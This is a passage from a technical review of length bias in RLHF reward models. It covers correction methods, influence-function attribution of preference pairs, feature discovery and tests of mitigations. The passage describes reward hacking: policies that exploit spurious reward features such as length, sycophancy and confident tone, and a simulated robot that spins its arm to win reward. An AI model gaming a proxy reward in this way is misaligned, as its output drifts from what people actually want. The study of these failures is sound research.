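The method assumes that true quality doesn't vary with length on average. RewardBench may come close enough to meeting this assumption for the correction to help. Where longer answers really are better, the curve includes their extra quality, so the correction subtracts it.

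*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea during training. A small network that receives only a response's length learns to predict the reward model's score. The reward model trains on preference pairs as usual, with an added objective of making its scores uncorrelated with those predictions. Training alternates between the two every eight steps. The predicted score rose steeply with length for short responses, flattened for longer ones and sometimes fell slightly at the end. A fixed penalty per token would therefore be too small for short responses and too large for long ones.

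The chosen response was longer in 58% of the test pairs, which came from HH. The correction made the reward model less accurate on pairs where the chosen response was longer, more accurate on the rest, and slightly less accurate overall. Zhao and colleagues attribute the overall loss to the model no longer using length as a shortcut. As with Bu and colleagues' balanced model, that interpretation depends on whether the raters had good reasons to choose the longer response.

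*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sorts responses into bins by length and penalises the reward model when the distribution of its scores differs between bins. One version applies the penalty to all responses together, which also suppresses any real link between length and quality. Another applies it separately to chosen and rejected responses, so chosen responses can still be longer and score higher. The method's causal diagram includes an arrow directly from length to the human label. Because the method assumes that raters are biased, its success can't confirm that they are.

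The most recent of these methods, from Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, edits only the last layer of a finished reward model, a list of weights w that turns the model's internal representation of a response into a score. The researchers first train an encoder to recognise attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy, using natural differences between responses and deliberate rewrites. For each attribute they find the direction C along which the internal representation changes with it, then remove part of the weights' component in that direction:

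new w = w − λ · [ (w · C) / (C · C) ] · C

A λ of 1 would eliminate that direction's effect on the score. The researchers choose the largest edit that reduces accuracy on held-out preference pairs only slightly. For each new dataset, the method applies only the edits for attributes that strongly influence the scores there, and it selects them without labels.

A reward model built on Mistral-7B agreed with the voters only 20.3% of the time on Arena votes selected so that style and preference conflict. Editing several attributes raised agreement to 56.1%. The average gain on these votes across five reward models was 18.0 points. The researchers also trained policies against the edited Mistral model, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged the policies' answers less verbose and about as good.

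### What a successful fix proves

None of these fixes shows where the preference for length came from. In the hypothetical example from the first section, subtracting 0.002 per token from the reward would stop the lengthening even though the labels caused it. A length penalty works equally well against a preference that came from pretraining.

*BIASREDUCER* tested a change to the data as one of its baselines, training models further on the shuffled pairs of *RRM*. On the Mistral model, this raised agreement with the conflicting Arena votes from 20.3% to 27.5%, far less than the edit did. The edit acts on the preference wherever it came from, while new pairs have to outweigh what the model has already learned, so the smaller gain doesn't show that the data contributed little to the original problem.

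Some of these fixes also change the data. To test their corrected reward models, Huang, Qiu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues used them to relabel preference pairs, then trained policies on the new labels with ordinary DPO. The correction leaves the reward model's training data unchanged, but the policy trains on different preferences. If the policy's answers become shorter, that supports the data explanation at least as much as the rival explanation.

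To separate the effect of the loss from that of the preference data, researchers would need to vary both. For example, they could use pairs that favour longer responses and pairs that don't, and train one model on each set with ordinary DPO and another with a length-neutral loss. The length of the four models' answers would show how much each change matters alone and whether the loss matters only when the labels favour longer responses. The SamPO paper reports a similar experiment, which used two losses on pairs where the longer response was chosen and pairs where the shorter one was, but it compares the models' benchmark scores and implicit rewards rather than the length of their answers.

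## Tracing length bias to individual preference pairs

Comparing two datasets can show that one makes a model's answers longer, but not which of its preference pairs cause the increase. A developer who knew could correct those pairs and keep the rest. Retraining with one pair left out at a time would measure each pair's effect directly, but it would take thousands of training runs, so researchers estimate the effects from a single run.

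### What an influence score measures

The usual tool is the influence function, which comes from statistics. Suppose that a reward model has finished training and we give one of its pairs slightly more weight. The parameters would shift a little, and so would the model's loss on a separate set of pairs, called the validation set. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimate that second change as

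influence of pair i = − ∇L(validation)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(pair i)

Here ℓ is the Bradley–Terry loss on the training pair, L is the total loss on the validation set, and ∇ is the gradient, which measures how fast a loss changes with each parameter. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and it measures how strongly the other pairs constrain the parameters. A positive score means that giving the pair more weight would raise the validation loss, so the pair is harmful as measured on that set.

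A toy reward model shows how much depends on the validation set. Let the reward be w times the length of the response, with nothing else in it. If the chosen response in pair i is dᵢ tokens longer than the rejected one, and the model gives the recorded choice a probability of pᵢ, the formula reduces to

influence of pair i = C · (1 − pᵢ) · dᵢ

where C is the same for every pair. If the shorter response won in every validation pair, C is positive, and every training pair won by the longer response counts as harmful, whether or not that response deserved to win. If the longer response won in every validation pair, C is negative and all the scores change sign. A real reward model has many other features, but the validation set still decides what counts as harm.

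The Hessian of a model with eight billion parameters is too large to invert, so Min and colleagues trained only a small add-on with 42 million parameters and used an approximation that needs only dot products between gradients. They also compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. The calculation for 100,000 pairs then takes about 11 hours instead of 29. The formula assumes a convex loss that training has fully minimised, which isn't true of neural networks, so the scores need testing on data where the answer is already known.

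### A planted length bias

Min and colleagues built a length-biased dataset from 15,000 pairs in the helpfulness part of Anthropic HH. In a fifth of the pairs, they labeled the longer response as the winner, which meant flipping the label wherever the rater had chosen the shorter one. They flipped 984 labels, or 6.56% of the total. They then trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B and computed influence scores with a validation set they call Concise, made up of 2,629 other HH pairs in which the rater had chosen the shorter response.

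Pairs in which the rater chose the shorter response are worth using because their labels should be more reliable than average. If raters tend to prefer longer responses, a rater who picks the shorter one probably has a reason to.

The table compares influence scores with four other ways of ranking the pairs. Two use the reward model's certainty about the recorded choice, and two use the distance between a pair and the validation pairs in the model's activations. The AUC is the probability that a randomly picked flipped pair ranks above a randomly picked unflipped one. The last column gives the share of unflipped pairs that the detector does not flag when its threshold is set to catch 80% of the flipped pairs.

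| Detector | AUC | Unflipped pairs left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Influence score | 0.800 | 66.4% |
| Confidence | 0.616 | 36.1% |
| Entropy | 0.589 | 33.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.582 | 30.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.576 | 27.7% |

At the same false-alarm rate, influence scores also detected slightly more flipped pairs than GPT-4o did by reading the responses, and many more than Gemini 1.5 Pro did.

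Even with an AUC of 0.80, the detector does not produce a reliable list of bad labels. At the threshold in the last column, it flags 787 flipped pairs and about 4,700 unflipped ones, so only one flagged pair in seven was deliberately flipped. Some of the others may contain real mistakes by the raters.

The comparison also omits an obvious baseline: flagging every pair in which the longer response was chosen. This would catch all the planted pairs, since the chosen response is longer in each of them. In the HH pairs that Min and colleagues held out for validation, the longer response was chosen about 57% of the time. If the training pairs were similar, this baseline would have an AUC of about 0.69, better than all four rival detectors. Influence scores do add some information beyond length, but most of their advantage over chance could come from differences in length alone.

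The AUC was very different with other validation sets. With 3,492 HH pairs won by the longer response, it fell to 0.202, almost as far below 0.5 as 0.80 is above it, as the toy model predicts. With pairs won by the shorter response in HelpSteer2, a dataset with newer responses and more varied prompts, it was 0.620. The HelpSteer2 set had only 145 pairs, but that probably doesn't explain the lower AUC, because about 50 HH pairs were enough to get close to the best result. A developer with no trusted labels from the same source might do better with the crude length check.

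### Real labels and retraining

Planted mistakes only stand in for the mistakes raters make, so Min and colleagues trained another reward model on the original labels and used the Concise set again to find the 100 pairs with the most harmful scores. Four people, two of whom co-wrote the paper, compared the responses without seeing the recorded choice. They preferred the rejected response in 47 pairs and the chosen one in 38, and called 15 ties. In 100 random pairs, they preferred the rejected response in 13 and the chosen one in 69.

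One flagged pair is about whom to call when locked out of a car. The chosen response recommends an app for finding someone to jump-start the car and explains how to use it. The shorter, rejected response suggests calling the manufacturer's roadside assistance number.

The gap between 47 and 13 is far too large for chance, so the scores can identify doubtful labels in real data. It's less clear that length caused them. The factor (1 − pᵢ) gives a larger score to any pair whose label the model considers improbable, and a careless label is improbable whatever the lengths. Random pairs are also a weak control, since the longer response won in only slightly more than half of them. Comparing the flagged pairs with random pairs won by the longer response would show whether doubtful labels are more common among the flagged pairs than in that group as a whole.

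Next, Min and colleagues returned to the data with planted flips, reversed the labels of the pairs with the most harmful scores, and retrained. The table gives each reward model's accuracy on validation pairs won by the shorter response and on those won by the longer one. The last column is the average of the two, weighted by the number of pairs.

| Training labels | Shorter won | Longer won | All pairs |
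|---|---|---|---|
| With planted flips | 49.9% | 44.9% | 47.1% |
| 3.28% of labels reversed | 54.5% | 42.8% | 47.9% |
| 6.56% reversed | 59.4% | 40.8% | 48.8% |
| 9.84% reversed | 64.1% | 38.1% | 49.3% |
| Original HH labels | 58.5% | 41.8% | 49.0% |

The paper emphasises the first column, where accuracy rises by 14 points and passes that of the model trained on the original labels. It suggests that the extra reversals also removed bias that was already in HH. But accuracy on the other pairs falls by 7 points. Together, these changes are a shift of about 10.5 points towards picking the shorter response and a gain of about 3.7 points in average accuracy. Many unflipped pairs rank highly, so most of the reversed labels probably weren't planted. Correcting labels this way seems to have done more to move the model towards the validation set than to restore the raters' choices.

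The last column is a bigger problem. None of these reward models, including the one trained on the original labels, does better than chance over all the validation pairs, and all of them pick the shorter response more often than the longer one. Reward models normally do much better on HH; the one that Oprea and Bâra trained had a ROC-AUC of 0.74. Either the models learned very little about quality or the published accuracies contain an error. The detection results suggest that the original model had learned something, so an error is at least as likely.

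Min and colleagues also tried correcting the labelling rule instead of individual labels. They simulated an expert and five non-experts who scored HelpSteer2 responses as weighted sums of correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The expert gave verbosity a slightly negative weight, while all the non-experts rewarded it. The researchers used influence scores based on the expert's 432 validation pairs to split the non-experts' labels into helpful and harmful halves, then fitted a classifier to that split to get new weights. Agreement with the expert, initially about 73%, rose by 15.8%. The resulting reward models' accuracy rose by only 2.2%, so a large improvement in labels can have a small effect on the model trained on them.

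### Do a few easy pairs carry the bias?

Singhal and colleagues suspected that reward models learn to favour length from a few easy pairs. During training, the two responses in a pair usually received nearly equal scores. When the scores differed widely, the longer response usually scored higher, whether or not it was the preferred one.

They averaged each pair's gap over every pass through the data except the first, which they considered too noisy, and called this average the model's confidence in the recorded choice. Confidence is negative when the model ranks the pair wrongly. When they grouped the pairs by confidence, longer-is-better accuracy rose steadily from the lowest group to the highest, most clearly on WebGPT.

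This is convincing evidence that the reward models used length, but it doesn't show that they learned to do so from the confident pairs. The toy model that rewards only length would give the same chart, because its score gap for a pair is w times the difference in length. Pairs with very unequal lengths would get confident predictions, right or wrong, and pairs with similar lengths would get score gaps near zero, even if w had been learned from all the pairs together. Reward models trained only on low-confidence pairs, in the retraining described earlier, still favoured length on all three datasets, which also suggests that the confident pairs were not the only source of the bias.

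Influence scores computed after training are unlikely to settle which preference pairs caused the length bias. Once the chosen response scores 4 points higher than the rejected one, the factor (1 − pᵢ) in the pair's gradient is only 0.018, compared with 0.5 when the scores are equal. An easy pair therefore gets an influence score near zero. That is correct if the remaining pairs would have taught the model the same thing, but misleading if a few easy pairs had a lasting effect early in training.

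### Finding features without naming them first

Min and colleagues decided in advance to look for length, but other researchers search preference data for whatever separates chosen from rejected responses, then name what they find. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues do this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a long list of numbers into a few features that people can often interpret. They represent each response as a text embedding, subtract one embedding from the other, and break the difference into 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A language model describes each feature from examples, and a regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of being chosen.

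Across seven datasets, the features captured about two thirds of a reward model's advantage over guessing. Movva and colleagues deliberately excluded length from these results by controlling for the difference in word count in every regression, because they already regarded it as a well-known preference. They note that features resembling length emerge without this control. Their analysis is therefore consistent with length predicting choices, but it doesn't measure how strongly or identify the pairs responsible.

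At equal length, headings, lists and bold text raise a response's win rate on Chatbot Arena by 19 points. In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, writing paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers the win rate by 48 points, although an estimated 18% of the annotators prefer paragraphs. As with the votes on Compar:IA, some of the apparent preference for length may be a preference for formatting.

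The same features can be traced to individual pairs. On Chatbot Arena, one feature marks pairs in which a model refused a request, often a harmful one, and lost. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the altered data. It scored 46.2% on the safety questions in RewardBench 2. A model trained on the original labels scored 8.9%, and guessing gives 25%. The retrained model's other scores hardly changed. Movva and colleagues didn't try this with a feature related to length.

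In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) ran a supervised fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B over the roughly 260,000 preference pairs in Dolci, the data behind Olmo 3, before training it with DPO. The researchers turned the model's internal activations into features with a sparse autoencoder and grouped the features into clusters. They then measured how much more often each cluster appeared in chosen responses than in rejected ones. These differences predicted which features would become more common after DPO, with an R² of 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. For features tied to particular kinds of prompt, the R² was 0.58.

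Length also complicates this work, because a longer response has more chances to activate any feature. A dataset with long chosen responses will therefore seem to favour nearly every feature. To find what is specific to one part of the data, Bhalla and colleagues compare it with the rest, which subtracts any length bias shared by the whole dataset. The R² of 0.9 seems to come from the raw differences, without this subtraction. If so, length may account for some of it, because longer answers would make common features more frequent in both the chosen responses and the trained model's answers.

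Dolci is also a poor place to look for length bias, since its developers had already limited the length gap in its chat pairs. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary of the study, lists longer answers first among the things a reward can encode by accident, but its case studies cover other behaviour, including invented links, praise for nonsensical physics theories and weaker refusals of harmful requests. Ai2 (2026), the institute that released Dolci, describes how the published pairs let the researchers trace part of the problem with refusals to individual examples, but it reports nothing similar for length.

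The study comes closest to addressing length in its work on formatting. The researchers targeted one habit at a time, such as bold text, tables or emojis, and tried to stop DPO from teaching it to the model. Most of their methods reduced the other habits too, as if the model had learned a single general style. If length is part of that style, removing the pairs that teach either lists or length might reduce both.

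### From a pair's score to longer answers

All the successes so far involve planted biases or behaviour other than length. Planted biases are probably easier to find. Each label that Min and colleagues flipped marks as preferred a response that a rater had judged worse, so the pair looks wrong in content as well as in length. Real raters may favour length mostly when two responses are about equally good, and then neither label is clearly a mistake. Bhalla and colleagues also had more success with a planted behaviour. They added references to goblins to the training data, which made the model mention goblins in about half its answers, and several of their methods largely prevented this. Of four narrow habits that the model learned from Dolci without any planting, even the best method reliably reduced only one, inventing links.

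Min and colleagues' scores are also about the loss of a reward model, and they trained no policy. The influence formula works for any quantity that depends smoothly on the parameters, so a researcher could replace the validation loss with the average length of a DPO model's answers. The gradient of that average is

∇(average length) = average of (length − average length) · ∇log π(y)

taken over answers sampled from the policy. None of these studies computed it.

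By a rough estimate, a single preference pair has little effect on answer length. Under the simplified assumptions of the previous section, training lengthens answers by about g/β tokens, where g is the mean length gap between chosen and rejected responses. In a dataset of n pairs, one pair with a gap of d tokens contributes d/n to that mean, so it adds about d/(nβ) tokens to the average answer. For a gap of 100 tokens in a dataset of 15,000 pairs, this is about 0.13 tokens when β is 0.05 and 0.013 tokens when β is 0.5.

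Any noticeable lengthening must therefore come from many pairs together, and adding up single-pair scores can misestimate their combined effect. Suppose a reward model gives the longer response a fixed bonus and is trained on 1,000 pairs, with the longer response preferred in 600. The best-fitting bonus is log(600/400), or 0.41. Removing one pair in which the longer response was preferred lowers the bonus by 0.0017, which suggests that removing 200 such pairs would lower it by 0.33, but it falls by 0.41, to zero. Removing 400 should lower it by 0.67 by the same reasoning, but it falls by 1.10. The errors could be worse in a large model, which can learn from the remaining pairs what it would have learned from the removed ones.

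Something like that seems to have happened with one of the stranger patterns in Dolci, a preference for fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Bhalla and colleagues filtered out the preference pairs that matched the pattern, but DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write such stories. They found a much larger group of similar examples in the supervised fine-tuning data, and suspect that other preference pairs had strengthened what the model learned there. Long answers are also common in fine-tuning data, so the same could be true of length.

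Attribution methods can also disagree about which pairs matter, as two did when Driss and colleagues applied them to Chatbot Arena votes. The safest check is to remove the suspected pairs as a group and retrain. Goodfire's *Probe based data attribution* reports doing this for OLMo 2 7B, which had become more willing to comply with harmful requests during DPO. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, flagged the pairs that seemed responsible. Retraining without them reduced the behaviour by 63%, and retraining with their labels swapped reduced it by 78%. The probe did better than gradient-based methods, a family that includes influence functions. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compared removing high-scoring examples with removing random ones from a set of 25,000 fine-tuning examples, and its title suggests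 that the results were disappointing. Neither study measured answer length, although counting tokens would be easier than judging harm.

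## What theory says about separating length from quality

If researchers removed every suspect preference pair, retrained the model and got shorter answers, they still wouldn't know whether raters had preferred the extra length or the content that came with it. More data of the same sort may not help, because different reward functions can fit the same comparisons equally well.

### What comparisons leave open

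Adding the same amount to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the choices that Bradley–Terry predicts, and Rafailov and colleagues show that it doesn't change the best policy either. A reward model is "not an absolute measurement device", as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it. These shifts do no harm in training, but they can mislead anyone who measures length bias by pooling many prompts. Because essays are long, adding 5 points to every answer to an essay prompt would strengthen the correlation between reward and length, but the policy would write the same answers.

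Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what unlimited comparison data could reveal. If raters make mistakes exactly as Bradley–Terry predicts, how often they choose each option shows how much better one is, but if they never make mistakes, their choices show only which is better. A judge model that always gives the same verdict on a pair is closer to a rater who never makes mistakes, so its labels reveal less about the size of its preferences. That size matters for length because doubling every reward has the same effect on the policy as halving β.

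Real datasets also lack many of the comparisons that would separate length from content. Suppose every useful fact in a dataset takes 50 words, and in each pair one response has one more fact and is therefore 50 words longer. If raters choose the longer response 60% of the time, a reward of 0.4 per fact fits their choices. So does a reward of 0.4 per 50 words, 0.2 per fact plus 0.2 per 50 words, or 0.8 per fact with a penalty of 0.4 per 50 words. All four have the same loss, however many such pairs the developer collects.

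The policy's answers can show the difference. Suppose the SFT model gives two facts in 100 words half the time, two facts in a rambling 300 words once in 10,000 answers, and three facts in 150 words the rest of the time. The table shows the exact solution for three of the rewards, with β = 0.1.

| Reward | 2 facts, 100 words | 3 facts, 150 words | 2 facts, 300 words | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
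| None (SFT model) | 50% | 50% | 0.01% | 125 words |
| 0.4 per fact | 1.8% | 98.2% | under 0.001% | 149 words |
| 0.2 per fact, 0.2 per 50 words | 1.8% | 97.2% | 1.1% | 151 words |
| 0.4 per 50 words | 0.1% | 3.0% | 97.0% | 295 words |

Under the evenly split reward, only 1% of answers ramble here, but halving β to 0.05 would raise that share to 37%. The dataset doesn't limit the score of a rambling answer, because no pair contains one. *ResponseRank* (2025) states the general rule that learned scores are comparable only between features connected by similar training comparisons.

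In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) produced this failure in simulated robots. They labelled pairs of movements using a known reward, then trained a reward model on 52,326 of the pairs. In a task of reaching a target with a robot arm, the reward model predicted 96.6% of held-out comparisons correctly. The policy trained on it folded the arm and spun it fast, and succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 83% for a policy trained on the known reward. In a feeding task, the spoon had nearly always approached from the front, and the reward model learned to give higher reward for moving it past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

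The labels in these experiments contained no preference for spinning, but the pairs didn't cover the movements that would have exposed the mistake. Gaps in a chat dataset could likewise lead a model to write long answers even if its raters had no length bias.

A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows another way for this to happen. A hidden variable raises both the quality of a response's content and its length. Simulated raters care only about content, but the reward model sees a noisy measure of content along with the exact length. It learns to reward length because length helps it guess the content. If content and length each have variance 1 and correlation ρ, and the noise has variance v, the best linear prediction of content gives length a weight of

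ρv / (1 + v − ρ²)

With ρ at 0.5 and v at 1, the weight on length is 0.29, compared with 0.43 for the noisy measure of content. With no noise, the weight on length is zero. A reward model that measures content more accurately should therefore rely less on length, which may be why the larger Vicuna model showed a weaker length correlation than the smaller one on the same WebGPT pairs.

The simulation also tests a statistical correction, which reduces the weight on length to about zero. This is correct only because length has no effect of its own in the simulation.

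### Length as a step between detail and approval

In real answers, detail takes words, so if training leads a model to explain more, its answers get longer. Readers may approve of the added explanation, in which case detail causes both the length and the approval. Length is also a mediator, a step on the path from a cause to its effect, because the extra words convey the detail to the reader. A method that stops answers from getting longer may therefore also stop them from explaining more.

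Shen and colleagues treat length as a confounder, an influence that distorts what the reward model learns about true preferences. If that is right, removing the effect of length leaves something closer to the true preferences. Lamparth and colleagues think length both adds to quality, by making an answer more comprehensive, and carries the effects of hedging and sycophancy. Preference labels alone aren't enough to determine which account is right.

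Mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect passes through length and how much doesn't. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment, applied it to document quality scores. Word count accounted for 32.6% of the effect on one task, with a 95% confidence interval from 17.7% to 52.8%, and 72.9% on another. These shares are valid only if no unmeasured factor affects both word count and quality. The paper calls this assumption strong, and a writer's care could easily be such a factor.

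*RRM*, by Liu and colleagues, interprets AlpacaEval's length control as estimating the part of a model's effect on preference that doesn't pass through length. If training improves answers by adding detail, which makes them longer, the estimate leaves out some of the improvement.

Researchers also have to decide how much of length's effect counts as bias. Zhao and colleagues trained a reward model to have no correlation with length, but acknowledge that this may be the wrong target because people often prefer thorough answers. *One Bias After Another* aims only to keep length from changing the reward when correctness stays the same. That works for school mathematics, but a request for advice may have no correct answer. Even complete data on raters' preferences wouldn't establish whether those preferences were justified.

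### The share depends on the comparison

The share of lengthening due to the data also depends on what would replace the data. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs of responses in which one is 50 words longer than the other. In half, the extra words contain a useful fact, and raters choose the longer response 70% of the time. In the other half, the extra words are padding, and raters still choose the longer response 55% of the time.

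Suppose the SFT model writes a short answer half the time, adds a fact a quarter of the time and adds padding a quarter of the time. With β at 0.5, the exact solution lengthens the average answer by 13.8 words. The table compares four ways of changing the data:

- Delete all the pairs, so that no preference training happens.
- Relabel them as raters with no liking for length itself would, so that padding wins 50% of the time and a useful fact 66%.
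- Balance them by dropping random pairs won by the longer response until it wins half of those left.
- Rewrite the padded responses without their padding.

| Change | Lengthening | Answers with the fact | Padded answers | Share of lengthening removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 words | 61% | 17% | |
| Delete | 0 | 25% | 25% | 100% |
| Relabel | 10.0 words | 55% | 15% | 28% |
| Balance | 2.8 words | 44% | 12% | 80% |
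| Rewrite, model rewards facts | 13.2 words | 64% | 12% | 5% |
| Rewrite, model rewards length | 17.2 words | 42% | 42% | −25% |

Each percentage correctly describes the effect of its own change. Balancing removes most of the lengthening, but it also removes many of the answers with a useful fact, as Bu and colleagues objected. After rewriting, no remaining pair shows how padding affects preference, so the reward model could learn to reward either the facts in the longer responses or their length. If it learns to reward length, the cleaner dataset makes the answers longer.

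Published results differ just as widely. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments on Stack, ordinary RLHF lengthened answers by 54 tokens. Relative to that result, balancing the pairs shortened answers by 109 tokens, while adding randomly paired responses shortened them by one. Dividing each reduction by the 54-token increase suggests that the data explains about 200% of the lengthening by the first method or about 2% by the second.

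The shares of several causes needn't add up to 100% either. Under the earlier approximation, a length gap of 4 tokens in the data and a β of 0.05 lengthen answers by 80 tokens. Closing the gap removes all 80, so the data's share is 100%. Raising β to 0.5 instead removes 72, so the training method's share is 90%.

The shares can also add up to less than 100%. If the labels and pretraining are each enough to push answers to a 256-token limit, removing either one doesn't change the length, and both get a share of zero. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, would make the shares sum to 100% by averaging each cause's effect over all the orders in which researchers could remove the causes. The result would still depend on the replacement dataset and β.

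### When removing one bias moves another

So far, the question has been what a change to the data removes. Lamparth and colleagues ask what else changes when developers correct a reward for one feature. They fit the reward on a fixed test set as a weighted sum of features such as length, confidence and sycophancy. Any change that brings the weight on one feature closer to zero is a single-axis mitigation. The simplest one is

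new reward = reward − (weight on length) × length

On the test set, this sets the weight on length to zero and leaves the other weights unchanged, so a check for length bias on that set will always pass. Lamparth and colleagues instead classify a mitigation by whether it changes, on average, the true quality of the trained policy's answers, and whether it changes any spurious feature other than length.

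| True quality | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A mitigation can also change category when developers use a different test set to estimate the weight, such as one labelled by people instead of a judge model.

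Their length-penalty experiment is an example of harmful substitution. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, with four random seeds per setting. Under the penalty, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote shorter answers but became less accurate on TriviaQA and expressed more confidence. As the penalty rose, confidence also became a worse guide to correctness, with its ROC-AUC falling from 0.72 to 0.65. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, and sycophancy showed no reliable change.

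Lamparth and colleagues argue that the penalty discouraged hedging, which reward models treat as a lack of confidence, and so pushed training towards confident answers. That is plausible, but confidence rose by only 0.04. Shorter answers may also have left out intermediate steps that helped the model recall facts, which would hurt performance on open questions more than on multiple-choice ones.

### Why a fixed test set isn't enough

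Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed test set can always distinguish successful mitigation from contaminated success, harmful substitution and overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. They construct four cases that differ only in the SFT model. All four use the same test set, the same learned reward (length + confidence + quality) and the same mitigation, which removes length.

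In the SFT model's answers, length, confidence and quality follow a normal distribution, each with variance 1. Length has correlation c with confidence and q with quality, while confidence and quality are uncorrelated. Removing the reward for length changes the exact solution's average confidence by −c/β and its average quality by −q/β, because features that are positively correlated with length decline with it. The table uses β = 0.5.

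| c | q | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | +1 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −1 | −0.5 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | Overcorrection |

Every test-set score is the same in all four cases, because nothing that goes into it has changed.

"Substitution" is an odd name for the third case, because confidence falls there and the policy relies less on both spurious features. The case qualifies because the definition counts any change in another spurious feature, whether an increase or a decrease. If c were −0.5 instead, confidence would rise while quality fell, so the bias would actually move to confidence, and the proof would still work.

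The theorem proves that such cases exist, not that they are common. It assumes that each conversation has a single turn and that training reaches the exact solution. It also assumes that rewards and features are bounded, so the proof cuts off the tails of the normal distributions. No feature may duplicate another, and each must be able to vary while the others stay fixed. Text meets the last condition only roughly, since a very short answer cannot contain many exclamation marks.

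The proof also assumes that the test set differs from the SFT model's own answers. If the test set consisted of those answers and β were known, a tester could estimate the effect of training by weighting each answer by exp(reward/β). The estimate becomes unreliable when the trained policy favours answers the SFT model rarely writes, such as the one-in-10,000 ramble in the earlier example.

The results extend to DPO if a mitigation edits the implicit reward directly. Methods such as R-DPO and SamPO change the loss instead, so a tester has to compare the policies trained with and without the change.

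### Testing the trained policy

Lamparth and colleagues tested two published corrections for length on five reward models, using the corrected scores to pick the best of several answers. One of these, the calibration method of Huang, Qiu and colleagues, cut the average absolute correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037 when all prompts were pooled. Within individual prompts, however, all four of the newer reward models ended up with a negative correlation, and for three of them it was stronger than before the correction. The pooled figure therefore greatly overstated the method's success, because a policy only chooses between answers to the same prompt.

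They also reviewed 30 published mitigations and found none with enough evidence to certify success. True quality fell in at least one setting for five of them, though the evidence for two of these comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. For another 12, the developers reported better answers from the trained policy but didn't track enough other features. For the remaining 13, they didn't measure the change in the trained policy's quality. This doesn't mean that these 25 failed, since most of their developers weren't trying to meet this standard.

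As a remedy, Lamparth and colleagues propose testing the trained policy's own answers and tracking several features. They prove that the average changes in true quality and in every listed spurious feature are enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from their definitions, and the hard part in practice is measuring true quality. They recommend a quality test independent of the reward, at least two SFT models from different families, and measurements of length, confidence and sycophancy.

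Their data suggests why sycophancy belongs on the list. They collected 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter, so a penalty on length could favour sycophantic answers. Even a clean result would cover only the features the tester measured.

Lamparth and colleagues suggest applying the length correction at partial strength when quality falls. If a weaker version improves quality, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction was removing something useful along with the length. They read the length-balancing results of Singhal and colleagues and of Bu and colleagues as consistent with overcorrection. Neither group tried partial balancing, so it is unclear whether a milder version would have kept the useful detail.
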